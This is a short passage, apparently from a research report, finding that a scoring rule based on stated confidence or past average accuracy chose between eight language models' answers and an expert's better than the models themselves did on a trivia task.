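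Overruling the models' choices raised scores without any training. In a separate trivia task, the researchers kept the answers of eight models and of the expert fixed, and used the scoring rule to choose between them based on each model's stated confidence. This scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. Scores were just as high when the researchers replaced the confidence on each question with a single number, the model's average accuracy on earlier questions.

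A model's choices can therefore track its confidence and still be poor. The models that took help at a guaranteed loss made choices that correlated with their confidence, but they chose badly. The rule based on average accuracy chose better than the models did, even though it used no information about the model's state on any individual question. A better measure of confidence might still improve such a rule. The stated ratings in this task were crude, and one model gave every question the same rating.
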